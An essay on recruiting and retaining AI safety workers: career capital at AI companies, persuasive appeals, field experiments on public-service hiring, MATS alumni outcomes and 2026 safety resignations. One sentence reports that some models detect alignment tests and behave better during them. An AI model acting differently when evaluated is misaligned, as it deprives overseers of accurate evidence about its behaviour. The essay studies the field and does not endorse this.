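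An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours defended even jobs that advance AI capabilities. About 6,000 authors took part in NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2021, so the adviser argued that one more researcher would add only 1/6,000 to the effort, while safety would gain much more from what the researcher learned. But someone hired by a leading company is likely to contribute more than an average author, and if 600 people followed the advice, they would add a tenth to the effort. 80,000 Hours was wary of the argument because people could use it to justify unethical acts.

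*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against joining AI companies for the experience. Its writer always tells such engineers not to join, but used to believe in the idea until a colleague pointed out how high the companies' hiring standards were. Anyone they would hire as a machine learning researcher can probably already do good research elsewhere. The post also describes the companies as poor places to learn, with high turnover, chaotic teams and little mentoring.

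This is a good reply about skills, but it does not deal with contacts, credentials or savings. Someone who could do good research elsewhere may also not get hired to do it, because so many organisations lack people to supervise newcomers. The post's main and more serious objection is that most safety research at the companies helps them to continue building dangerous systems, or gives them an excuse to. If so, a newcomer's career capital would have to be worth more than the harm she does while acquiring it.

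The job may also change what she wants to do with her career capital. 80,000 Hours counts character as career capital because colleagues influence what people believe, and some of the people it consulted warned that someone in such a job might start taking the risks less seriously for no good reason. High pay can make it hard to leave at the right time. Later employers that value independence, such as governments and outside evaluators, may distrust someone who still owns shares in her former employer.

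The value of career capital is roughly proportional to the number of years a person can use it, so someone who expects AI to transform the world by 2030 has little reason to spend three years accumulating it. 80,000 Hours has argued that such forecasts should not much affect whether someone takes a doctorate in machine learning. That advice is harder to accept now, because the organisations MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, as AI takes over the work.

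Advisers have become more cautious. When 80,000 Hours revised its review of these jobs in August 2024, it said that events over the previous year had increased its concern (Koehler 2024). Its more recent guide, *What should you do next?*, tells staff at the companies that they have rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon. Its examples include Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK institute. This advice to use career capital would make little sense unless Leung and others had first acquired some at a company.

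*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, October 2026) urged researchers to leave. Bengio granted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but argued that safety efforts inside the companies were not slowing the race enough. He has an interest in persuading them, since he is recruiting for LawZero, his own non-profit, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. But that funding also strengthens his case, because newcomers who want experience and a decent salary now have more alternatives to those companies than they had in 2023.

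Career capital is therefore no longer a strong reason for someone who wants to work on safety to choose an AI company if they have a comparable offer from METR or a government institute. It is still a fairly good reason for someone who needs to learn how commercial models work, has a specific safety role and could afford to resign.

### Engineers, managers and dissenters

Many of the people the field lacks could join for ordinary career reasons. MATS's interviewees wanted more senior engineers, who are much better than juniors at spotting bad AI-written code, and more people to run projects and coordinate organisations. Such people usually have years of industry experience and already have good jobs. METR advertised for a head of operations with "a deep passion for ensuring AI is positive for humanity", but someone who only wanted to run a good organisation could do most of the job well.

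A career motive gives people less reason to do work that brings no reward. Suppose a researcher suspects a mistake in a popular safety test. Checking would take her four months, the result would annoy the test's designers, and she would have nothing to publish if they turned out to be right. A colleague who cares mainly about advancement would choose another project. Many people who care about safety might do the same, but their concern would at least give them a reason to spend the four months.

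Dissent can cost employees money. Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing staff choose between promising not to criticise the company and risking their shares. Anyone who had taken the job for the money would have signed. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that important colleagues who were staying publicly endorsed his warning. Doing so probably didn't help them at work. Coxon said that others had accepted the AI race as inevitable and were keeping their heads down.

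Ambitious people sometimes have reason to speak out. Benton already had a job lined up at METR when he published his criticisms, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later founded a research group and co-wrote a widely read forecast. Critics have less to lose when there are more such jobs. Career capital also makes it easier to speak out, because savings can cover the rent and a good reputation makes people listen. Carlsmith says he will try to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic, which suggests he can imagine wanting to leave for reasons other than a better offer.

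## Recruitment: who responds to which appeal

MATS advertised its fellowship as a way to launch a career. Introductory courses on effective altruism have often begun with moral philosophy instead, including the claim that future people matter as much as people alive today. Each appeal can attract people who would ignore the other, but it can also put people off.

### Philosophy first or risk first

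In 2022, Nanda's *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* proposed that such courses lead with the probability of catastrophe and leave most of the philosophy for later. He thought a 1% chance of extinction was alarming enough on most moral views. He also thought that newcomers will accept only so many strange ideas and that each further claim risks losing them, so if a student accepts just one, it should be the claim about risk. Someone who believes that AI could well kill everyone will support most of what the field recommends, whatever she thinks about future people, but a longtermist who considers AI harmless will not.

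Nanda supposed that people differ in how easily they can come to believe in longtermism and in the risk. Suppose 40 of 100 students could accept longtermism and 40 could accept the risk. If the two are independent, a course that depends on both could persuade 16 students, while one that depends only on the risk could persuade 40. If they are the same 40 students, leaving out longtermism adds nobody. The overlap is probably somewhere in between, since the two beliefs are correlated among effective altruists.

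One critic replied that students who sign up for these courses are unusual in that they tend to enjoy ethical reasoning and to have other moral demands on their careers, such as poverty or factory farming. Telling such a student that AI is important may not be enough, because she already has an important problem to work on and needs a reason to rank AI above it. Longtermism offers a reason that a teacher can explain in a few sentences, whereas Nanda's minimal case for AI risk takes more than a page. The critic also thought that accepting one strange idea, longtermism, makes people more willing to investigate another, AI risk.

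The two also remembered their students differently. Nanda had run introductory courses in which many participants found longtermism weird, and he suspected that many people who later called themselves longtermists were deferring to a perceived consensus. His critic had seen participants accept longtermism fairly easily but hesitate over the claims about risk, though neither gave figures. AE Studio found that effective altruists overestimate how longtermist their community is, which gives Nanda's suspicion some support.

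In the end they largely agreed. Nanda was happy to keep some longtermism in the course if it came after the material on risk and teachers made clear that students could reject it and still work on AI. He objected to making it look like a requirement for that work. In a later comment on *We should say more than x-risk is high*, he called longtermism an "unnecessarily exclusionary" way to present the subject.

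Nanda admitted that recruits under his proposal might learn that AI is important without learning how to compare problems, and so might not switch when a more important one came along. That would be a serious fault in a movement that exists to find the best causes, but it matters less to a company or institute that needs someone to test AI models, because the employer has already chosen the problem.

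In *EA and Longtermism*, Claire Zabel, who made grants at Open Philanthropy, hoped to attract a broader group, including people whose reasons have nothing to do with effective altruism of any kind. She worried that the usual framing was keeping some of them away. The strongest counterargument she could think of was that she knew relatively few people working full-time on AI or biosecurity who had come because of existential risk alone, though this seemed less true in 2023 than in 2022. But there may have been few such people because few recruiters had used that appeal. Comparing the two appeals would require knowing how many people had heard each.

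Appeals that lead with danger also repel some people. MacAskill, commenting on *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, reported that a lot of people hate the idea of AI risk and see it as "doomsday cultism". He had encountered less hostility to longtermism while publicising his book on it.

### Whether leaving out longtermism is honest

Lifland had a different objection, that the simpler pitch felt somewhat dishonest. His cost estimates had left him unsure of Alexander's claim that concern for present people usually leads to the same choices as longtermism. If a recruiter considers future people decisive but tells a student that present lives are reason enough, he is giving her an argument he does not rely on himself. Lifland thought honesty mattered most with people who would do the research, because he wanted them to have coherent reasons for doing it. He was less sure about donors and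 even less sure about policymakers.

Whether the pitch is dishonest depends on what the recruiter claims. A campaigner who wants cycle lanes because of climate change can honestly tell drivers that the lanes reduce traffic, if they do. A longtermist can likewise say that AI threatens everyone now alive and that safety research needs more people. He should not say that safety research is the best career for someone who cares only about present people unless he has compared it with the alternatives and believes that it is. If a student asks why he chose this work over work on malaria, he should tell her. Nanda's position is easier because he is not a longtermist and the simple pitch is close to his own view.

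Lifland recommended that recruiters describe the risks, and say they may be close, before using the word "longtermism". Recruiters would then add that they give the risks such high priority partly because humanity could have a long future. Lifland suggested comparing this with climate change, which people already care about partly because of its effects on future generations. This approach seems good because it takes only a minute longer, and a student who rejects the argument about the long future can still accept everything before it.

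### Conversations and readings for AI researchers

People who already do AI research may respond differently from students on an ethics course. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. The researchers said what they thought of each argument and whether they would work on alignment.

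Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of them, and 82 replied. Of those, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work. Nobody in that 15% had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview, so what people say at the end of a persuasive conversation may be a poor guide to what they do later.

It was also hard to predict whom the interviews would affect. Lasting effects were unrelated to how soon a researcher expected human-level AI or how convincing they found the two arguments. The best predictor was whether they said during the interview that they had changed their mind about something. Some researchers, particularly those at higher-ranked universities, were more receptive to the arguments. Hardly anyone was concerned about the risk unless they believed very general AI would eventually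 arrive. But Gates compared many variables without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of these patterns may be due to chance.

The researchers were asked what would get them to work on alignment, and they wanted to know about projects close to their existing interests and skills. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* describes a similar pattern in a 2021 survey by AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped newcomers. Academics were especially keen on reading lists, overviews and project ideas, while people in industry were more interested in jobs, internships, fellowships and credentials. Only 31 academics and 89 people from industry answered the question about what would help, and one of the organisers estimated that half of all respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. The organiser also recalled that many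 people, perhaps 20% to 70%, had asked for help that already existed. Telling them about it would have been an easy way to recruit.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, tested whether short readings change experts' views. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds were academics. Each received one of four texts at random:

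- an account of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher
- Bill Joy's essay on dangerous technologies, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic near future
- a magazine article about preventing the misuse of AI, which did not mention extinction and served as a comparison

Respondents rated nine statements about AI before and after reading. They found Russell's text the most convincing, and concern about catastrophe rose slightly overall, but none of the texts had a statistically significant effect. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text if they were evenly divided, so the experiment could have missed a small effect, and perhaps a moderate one.

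Field's other results suggest that many experts were already partly persuaded. Before the reading, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Experts who knew less about safety research also tended to be less worried, and 63% knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Field infers that unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism, and recommends teaching the concepts first. But familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether experts thought the risks overstated, and some experts may have learned about the subject because they were already worried.

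The interviews may have worked better than the readings because Gates could respond to each person's objections. Marius Hobbhahn, who has discussed AI safety with more than 100 academics, similarly advises explaining the arguments instead of trying to convince people, and sending papers that other academics respect. But Gates had no comparison group, and some people may have been polite when Gates asked them to judge the conversation. Field had a comparison group but did not check whether opinions changed later.

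Neither study measured whether anyone changed careers. A researcher may decide that AI is dangerous and keep improving image recognition, just as Ines accepted longtermism and kept writing accounting software. Gates's 15% is the closest measure, but "something new" could have meant just reading a paper.

### Experiments with health workers and civil servants

Much better evidence comes from outside AI. Economists have randomly varied how employers advertise public-service jobs, then examined who applied and, in two cases, how well those hired did the job.

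In 2010 the Zambian government began recruiting community health assistants, who visit rural households and refer people to clinics. For the experiment in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (2020), Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues randomly assigned half of 48 districts to display a recruitment poster about career prospects, with the phrase "boost your career" and examples of later jobs such as nurse and clinical officer. The other districts displayed a poster about serving the community. All the recruits then trained together for a year and received the same information about promotion, so later differences in their work should mainly reflect who had applied.

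The career poster attracted applicants with better exam results, and 25% of them hoped for a higher-ranking health post, compared with 19% in the other districts. They also scored slightly lower on prosociality, or concern for others, which Ashraf and colleagues measured by asking applicants whether they expected to stay in the community and how strongly they identified with it. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, and it seemed to be confined to the weaker applicants. The local selection panels mostly chose strong applicants, so the recruits in both groups were equally prosocial.

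Over 18 months, recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits and held about twice as many community meetings. The proportion of underweight children was about a quarter lower where they worked. These recruits were no more likely to leave. Household reports and government records supported the figures on visits, so better record-keeping by ambitious people probably does not fully explain the difference.

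Erika Deserranno found nearly the opposite in Uganda. The charity BRAC was recruiting women as part-time health promoters, who give free health advice and earn money by selling medicines and household goods. Their monthly earnings varied widely. Some of the 4,863 potential applicants read that they could earn up to 200,000 shillings (about $59) a month, others up to 30,000, and others at least 7,000 (about $2). Deserranno explains in *Does higher pay attract better applicants* that these figures came from existing workers' earnings, so she could change what people expected without inventing a wage.

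J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, a summary by a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports about three applicants per vacancy at the highest advertised earnings and two at the lowest. But women who had volunteered in health care were less likely to apply when the advertised pay was high. The women hired after seeing the higher figures gave less to a health charity in a private test of generosity and carried out fewer checks on mothers and babies. After two years, those who had seen the highest figure were 14 percentage points more likely to have left than those who had seen the lowest, which implies that roughly a third of the first group had left, compared with a fifth of the second.

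*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2012) studied a Mexican government programme that was hiring 350 people to improve public services in poor and often violent areas. The programme advertised a monthly wage of 5,000 pesos at 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 pesos at the other 41. J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* reports that applicants at the higher wage scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an IQ test and had earned 22% more in their previous jobs. They also scored slightly higher on motivation for public service. Higher pay raised the share of people who accepted a job offer from 43% to 58% and made them less reluctant to work in remote or violent places. The study did not measure job performance.

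| Study | Appeal | Concern for others | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashraf and colleagues, Zambia | Career instead of community | About equal among recruits | 29% more visits, equal retention |
| Deserranno, Uganda | Higher expected earnings | Lower | Worse, and more people left |
| Dal Bó and colleagues, Mexico | Higher wage | Slightly higher among applicants | Not measured |

### Why the results differ

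Ugandan women inferred from the advertised earnings what kind of job it was. BRAC's health programme was new to their villages, and the work combined selling goods with giving free care, so they couldn't tell which part mattered more. In a separate experiment, 47% of women who read about high earnings thought that the job put making money ahead of helping the community, compared with 40% of women who read about low earnings. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, argues that this impression discouraged the most public-spirited women. Such a misunderstanding was less likely with a health post in Zambia's civil service or a Mexican programme to improve public services. The Mexican wages also differed by only a third, while the highest Ugandan figure was nearly 30 times the lowest.

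Employers in Zambia also had much more choice than BRAC, which had two or three applicants per vacancy. They had 7.4 applicants for each post and could see the applicants' exam results, so they mostly didn't hire the less committed among the weaker candidates.

Disappointment may have added to the losses in Uganda. Most women who expected up to 200,000 shillings a month would earn far less. Ashraf and colleagues cite the 14-point difference as an effect of such disappointment, whereas their own recruits from the community districts found the job's prospects better than the poster had suggested. But disappointment can't easily explain why the Ugandan recruits differed in generosity from the start, so both explanations are probably partly right.

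### How far the results apply to AI safety

According to Ashraf and colleagues, a career appeal should work as it did in Zambia if the job has a social benefit that everyone knows about, employers can recognise the most able applicants, and those applicants have alternatives that reward ability more than the job does.

A post at a government institute or a non-profit evaluator probably meets the first condition, since the advertisement makes its purpose fairly clear. A safety post at an AI company is closer to the Ugandan case. The company both sells a product and tries to make it safe, and outsiders can't easily tell which of these aims the team mostly serves. If the advertisement leads with salary and shares, a person who cares about preventing catastrophe may conclude that the job mainly serves the product.

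Employers in AI safety can be very selective, as MATS's thousands of applicants show. A coding test or a published paper reveals some of an applicant's ability. But employers find it much harder to tell who will choose good research problems, and an interviewer may mistake confidence for judgment.

The third condition depends heavily on the employer. Suppose a government institute pays $130,000 a year, and two engineers could earn $130,000 and $500,000 elsewhere. The first might apply without caring about safety at all. The second would have to give up $370,000 a year, so if she applies, she probably cares a great deal about safety. The institute could raise its pay to $200,000 and still expect its most able applicants to be committed. If an AI company offers $500,000 for the same work, the second engineer would give up no pay, so her application is weak evidence of her motives.

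The Zambian result is therefore encouraging for governments and non-profits that want to pay more or advertise career prospects, but less so for companies that pay safety staff as much as they could earn anywhere. Some of these companies' staff may be just as committed, but the companies need another way to identify them.

Career appeals can also disappoint people, because most who respond will not get the career. Among 61 respondents to a survey about the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course, the vast majority said their next step would be to look for a job, internship or fellowship. A course promoted mainly as a route into employment will disappoint many of them. A course that also offers interesting ideas, or a better understanding of a danger they care about, gives them something even if they stay in their old jobs.

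None of these experiments compared one moral appeal with another, so a recruiter cannot learn from them whether to mention the student's family, everyone alive or people in the distant future. A fellowship could test this by randomly assigning universities to advertisements with different appeals and checking three years later which recruits were still doing useful work. Nobody appears to have published such a trial in AI safety as of 2026.

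### What employers look for

When MATS Research interviewed employers and funders in late 2025, technical organisations most wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing research programme. But most of them expected people who start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily work. They also wanted "research taste", the ability to pick promising problems and set priorities without constant guidance. Governance organisations wanted people who had worked in government, could explain technical matters clearly and would accept partial success. MATS Research calls its report a synthesis of impressions. It interviewed few governance organisations, so its findings about them are less reliable.

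Commitment to the mission hardly comes up. According to MATS Research, AI companies fill many engineering posts from their own staff, but may consider outside fellows with special expertise or strong "mission alignment" for safety research. Some interviewees wanted mentors to write a standard assessment of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence, but did not mention motives. Others proposed four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but leave even less time to learn why each one wants the job.

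Employers may still consider commitment. MATS Research asked mainly about skills, and a trusted colleague who recommends a candidate may already have considered whether she cares about the work. But an applicant can easily claim in a cover letter to have the passion METR asks for, and MATS cannot learn applicants' motives from its question about AI risks.

A recruit's motive matters less when the employer can easily check the work. Suppose an engineer has to make a model refuse dangerous requests more often without getting worse at coding. Her manager can test both results within days, and if they are good, it makes little difference whether she did the work for the salary. The same is true of someone who organises a conference or keeps a computing cluster running. Employers can recruit for such jobs with ordinary career appeals, as long as the tests measure what matters. Alignment tests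 don't always do this, because some models detect them and behave better during them.

When a research lead chooses between a fashionable subject and a neglected one, nobody may know for five years whether she chose well, and the fashionable subject will have brought her grants and citations either way. An evaluator deciding whether to report an ambiguous result that will annoy a company is in a similar position. In both roles, the employer depends on the person wanting the right answer, even when a different answer would be better for her career. The argument about introductory courses matters most for such decisions, because people who enjoy comparing priorities may be better at them. But they need not be longtermists. An evaluator's fear for her children could also give her a reason to report the result.

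The Ugandan study suggests looking at what candidates have done as well as what they say. Women who gave one standard deviation more to the health charity were 8 percentage points less likely to leave, and former health volunteers were 11 points less likely. An AI safety employer could give weight to unpaid work, but that would favour people who can afford to do it. MATS found that applicants' previous safety activities hardly predicted whether mentors wanted them, though it did not check whether those activities predicted who would stay.

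It might be better to ask referees whether the candidate has ever dropped a project because it no longer seemed useful, even though it was going well. This would add one question to the assessment that employers already want from mentors. Such questions will become more important if demand for junior technical work falls, as MATS Research's interviewees expect, because employers will not be able to check the work easily in many of the remaining jobs.

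## Retention: who stays, who leaves and why

Nobody can say how long a candidate will stay, because that depends on what happens after she joins as well as on her motives. Leaving an employer is also different from leaving the field. A researcher who moves from Anthropic to METR is still working on AI safety, while one who moves from a safety team to a model-building team at Anthropic is not. Anthropic's staff records would list only the first move as a departure, though only the second is a loss to AI safety.

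### What MATS alumni do

In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed former fellows from its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were doing alignment work (49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers). Only one (1.4%) reported doing capabilities work.

MATS originally put capabilities work at 7%, but excluded two people who had not completed the programme in that period and two who had replied late. Including the late replies would make the figure three out of 74, or 4.1%. According to MATS, one of the three was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which trains models on huge amounts of data before anyone adapts them for use. Another combined pretraining with alignment research at Anthropic, and the third worked on start-ups meant to improve AI safety. Even the people doing the work evidently find the boundary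 between safety and capabilities blurred.

The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, so about 85 people did not reply. If none of those 85 did alignment work, the share of all alumni doing it was 36%, and if all of them did, it was 90%. Alumni who had left the field had less reason to fill in a survey about alignment, so the true share was probably below the 78% found among respondents. Some respondents had also finished the programme less than a year before, which is not long enough to tell whether they would make a career of alignment.

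MATS said in its 2025 advertisement that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded active start-ups in the area. After the earlier survey, MATS had said it was looking up where each alum worked, since this is usually public. If the 80% comes from that search, non-response is a much smaller problem than in the survey. But MATS published the figure without a method or definition, and "security" may include jobs that the earlier survey would have left out.

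A third figure is harder to use. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports on a survey of 123 alumni in the third quarter of 2025. Its table covers 106 of them and shows 83–100% of each cohort working at an AI safety organisation, but its written summary gives 50–80% or more. Combining the cohorts in the table puts 95% of respondents at safety organisations and 81% at frontier AI companies. Both percentages could be right if most respondents were on safety teams at the companies, but MATS says its alumni also work at many non-profits and government bodies, so an error in classifying employers seems more likely. The analysis suggests treating the results as an upper bound, because the people who chose to respond were mostly engaged and successful.

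MATS has not broken down any of these figures by motive, so they don't show whether fellows who joined out of moral concern are more likely to stay in the field than those who joined out of interest in the research. One small clue about motive is that 30% of respondents to the 2024 survey said they would have taken part without any stipend, at a time when MATS was paying $4,800 a month. They wanted something other than the stipend, but it may have been a better job later, since 38% of respondents said that MATS had given them career capital that helped when they applied for jobs.

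### Strain and isolation

Nobody appears to have published a burnout rate for AI safety workers. A few remarks by MATS alumni in the 2024 survey suggest what wears people down. One had spent years applying for safety jobs that fitted their constraints. They had tried living on short-term grants, found it too stressful, and were starting to doubt that they would make much difference. Another described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and thought they would probably have been less committed to the field without the people they met through MATS. A third said the programme had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community, which slowed their involvement.

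None of these people mentioned changing their minds about ethics or the size of the risk. Their problems were money, loneliness and not belonging, which can make a longtermist leave as easily as anyone else. Among alumni, 82% called their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part, and 72% said the same of mentorship. Ryan and Deci thought connection with others mattered less than autonomy and competence for interest in a task, but it may matter more for staying in a career, particularly for the 29% who were working independently.

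Older evidence on people who leave effective altruism is also thin. In *Empirical data on value drift* (2018), Joey Savoie, a co-founder of the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, reviewed 38 people he had known in the movement's early years and judged that a large share had drifted away within five years. The sample was limited to his acquaintances, who joined when the movement had few paid jobs in AI safety to offer. Someone can now leave effective altruism and keep a job in AI safety, so even good figures on the movement would not measure how many people leave the field.

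### Cadets and zookeepers

Researchers have studied motives and persistence more carefully in other occupations. In *Multiple Types of Motives Don't Multiply the Motivation of West Point Cadets* (2014), Amy Wrzesniewski, Barry Schwartz and colleagues studied more than 10,000 cadets at the United States Army's officer academy over about a decade. New cadets rated how much various motives had influenced their decision to attend. These included motives internal to military service, such as wanting to become an army leader, and instrumental ones, such as wanting a good job later in life.

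Cadets with stronger internal motives were more likely to become officers, to serve beyond the required minimum and to receive early promotion. But instrumental motives weakened this advantage on all three measures. Among cadets equally keen to lead soldiers, those who had also enrolled to improve their job prospects tended to do worse.

One explanation is that thinking about rewards makes the work itself less motivating, as payment seems to have done for Deci's students with their puzzles. Another is that a cadet who wants a good job has a reason to leave the army when somebody offers her one, though this explains shorter service better than it explains fewer early promotions. Cadets who rated everything on the list highly may also have thought less about why they were there. The study was not an experiment, so it cannot rule this out.

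In the Zambian experiment, by contrast, the career poster brought in health workers who did more and were no more likely to leave. The results may differ because the Zambian recruits could pursue their ambitions by rising within the health service, or because Ashraf and colleagues followed them for only 18 months. An army officer with a degree and five years' experience can often earn more by leaving, as can an engineer on an AI safety team. If these outside opportunities explain the difference, career motives will help to keep people in AI safety only as long as the field itself offers them better jobs to move up to.

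Strong internal motives also have drawbacks. For *The Call of the Wild* (2009), Stuart Bunderson and Jeffery Thompson interviewed zookeepers and then surveyed 982 of them at 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. Most had university degrees, but their average pay was below $25,000 a year. Many felt they had a calling, meaning they were made for this work and had a duty to do it. Those with a stronger calling found more meaning in their jobs and identified more closely with their occupation. They were also more willing to sacrifice pay, free time and comfort. Managers can exploit this, because a keeper who cannot bear to abandon the animals will stay without a raise.

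The 30% of MATS alumni who would have joined without a stipend are in a similar position. A funder could have cut stipends without losing these fellows, at least at first, though it would have lost those who had no savings. AI companies pay too well to exploit people in quite this way. But a researcher who believes she must be at the company when a dangerous model arrives may put up with decisions she considers reckless, and her presence may reassure the public.

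Bunderson and Thompson also found that zookeepers who saw their work as a calling held their zoos to a higher standard, so they might be more critical of their employers despite being more devoted to the work. A disappointed zookeeper has few other places to do that work, but disappointed safety researchers can move to a non-profit or a government institute, and several have.

### The resignations of 2026

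Safety staff have been leaving AI companies in protest for some time. In an interview with Fortune (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo said he suspected that so many of his former colleagues had left OpenAI because, like him, they thought the company was fairly close to building AGI and unready for the consequences. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks. In February 2026, at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026), though their reasons varied.

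Jacob Coxon's resignation in September, only four months after he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, attracted far more attention. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors. But he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners, at a time when models were becoming harder to monitor. He also thought that excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pressing ahead.

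Anthropic staff must stay six months before they own any of their shares, so Coxon gave up his by leaving two months early. Anyone who was there mainly for the money would have waited. But he still had shares in OpenAI, which may have made the decision easier, and he had less to lose than someone with years of unvested shares. Reports describe him as a researcher or engineer but don't make clear how much of his work concerned safety. AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that he had decided to leave the industry. He also urged other staff to reconsider what they were doing, however, and such advocacy is itself AI safety work.

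David Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing products and improving its safeguards when something goes wrong. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to be as careful as nuclear power plant operators. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

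Robinson's job was to document how safe each new OpenAI model was, but he had come to think that the company's whole way of working was unsafe, which better reports would not fix. He also described himself as one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees, which shows how short careers there have been, though it partly reflects how fast the company has grown.

Joe Benton is the clearest example of someone who changed employers to pursue the same aim. He left Anthropic's safety team for METR because he thinks the public and governments will not demand restraint while they cannot see what the companies are building, and he wants to show that outsiders can check. He describes former colleagues who feel trapped because continuing may mean taking part in enormous harm, but less conscientious people may take their places if they stop.

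These people gave reasons that had little to do with the far future. Coxon's announcement warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Benton wrote of an industry "endangering all our lives", though he also feared that humanity could permanently lose power to AI. A longtermist could have written the same sentences, and people addressing the public tend to choose reasons it shares. Still, all the reasons they gave would be good ones on a present-centred view.

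### Leaving the employer and staying in the field

Benton fits a pattern in which strong moral motives keep people in the field but drive them out of particular companies. So do Kokotajlo, who later founded a research group, and Jade Leung, who went from OpenAI to the UK institute. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team and resigned in February 2026, does not fit it. He wrote that it was hard to let values govern actions, both for himself and for an organisation under constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". According to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*, he left technology to write poetry. Moral concern may have driven him out of both the company and the field.

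These examples also come from people who explained themselves in public. A researcher who leaves a safety team for a better-paid job at a search company rarely publishes an essay about it. A count of public resignations will therefore overestimate how often people leave for moral reasons, by an unknown amount.

Moral concern also keeps people at AI companies. Suppose two safety researchers care equally about preventing a catastrophe. One expects her replacement to be less careful and thinks managers sometimes listen to her, so she stays. The other thinks her work mostly helps the company launch models sooner, so she resigns. They disagree about the factual question of what would happen if they left, but an outsider who saw only their decisions might wrongly conclude that the one who stayed cared less.

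Some employees have tried to change the companies' course without resigning. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter to the United States government (Fortune, 2026). They asked it to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi gives a later total of 1,224 signatures and points out that the signers were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Signing was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, particularly when senior managers had signed too, so a signature is weaker evidence of a strong moral motive than a resignation is.

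Bengio addressed his October appeal to company employees who prioritize safety. He asked them to consider honestly whether their work might be helping to bring about a catastrophe, but he did not condemn those who stay. He also wrote that non-profits like his own lack time and people. The appeal thus asks researchers to change employers but keep working on AI safety, and a researcher who is at a company for the salary has little reason to respond.

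Bengio's appeal could change who stays at the companies. Suppose that 30 people on a safety team of 50 would object loudly to the launch of a dangerous model, and that 15 of those 30 take his advice and leave. If the company replaces them with people who want the pay and would keep quiet, the share who would object falls from 60% to 30%. Whether the appeal does more good than harm depends largely on what the 15 can achieve elsewhere. At METR or LawZero they might do better research and speak more freely, but they could no longer argue against a launch from inside the company.

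A resignation can also draw public attention to AI risk. Coxon's announcement had over 115 million views within about a day, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, helped by company heads who called for a slowdown. Few resignations will do as much. Fortune counted at least five notable departures or mass statements over safety since 2023 and noted that the earlier ones had attracted less attention. A researcher can resign from a job only once, so anyone considering it as a protest also has to judge whether a better moment will come.

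### How each motive fares when circumstances change

Nobody appears to have tracked how people with different motives respond when forecasts change or a research programme fails. The table and the rest of this discussion are therefore based on reasoning about what someone with only one of these motives would do.

| Motive | Danger now seems decades further off | Capabilities team offers far more pay | Her research stalls | She loses hope |
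|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermism | Stays | Probably refuses | Changes topic | Stays if she can still lower the risk at all |
| Concern for everyone now alive | May switch to global health | Refuses, unless she would give the money away | Changes topic or cause | Switches to global health |
| Fear for herself or her family | Loses much of her reason to stay | May accept, to provide for them | Changes topic | Spends more time with them |
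| Interest in the research | Stays if she still has funding | Accepts if the problems are better | Gets bored, or persists too long | Stays |
| Career benefits | Stays while the field is growing | Accepts | Leaves if she can no longer publish | Wants pay now, not career capital |

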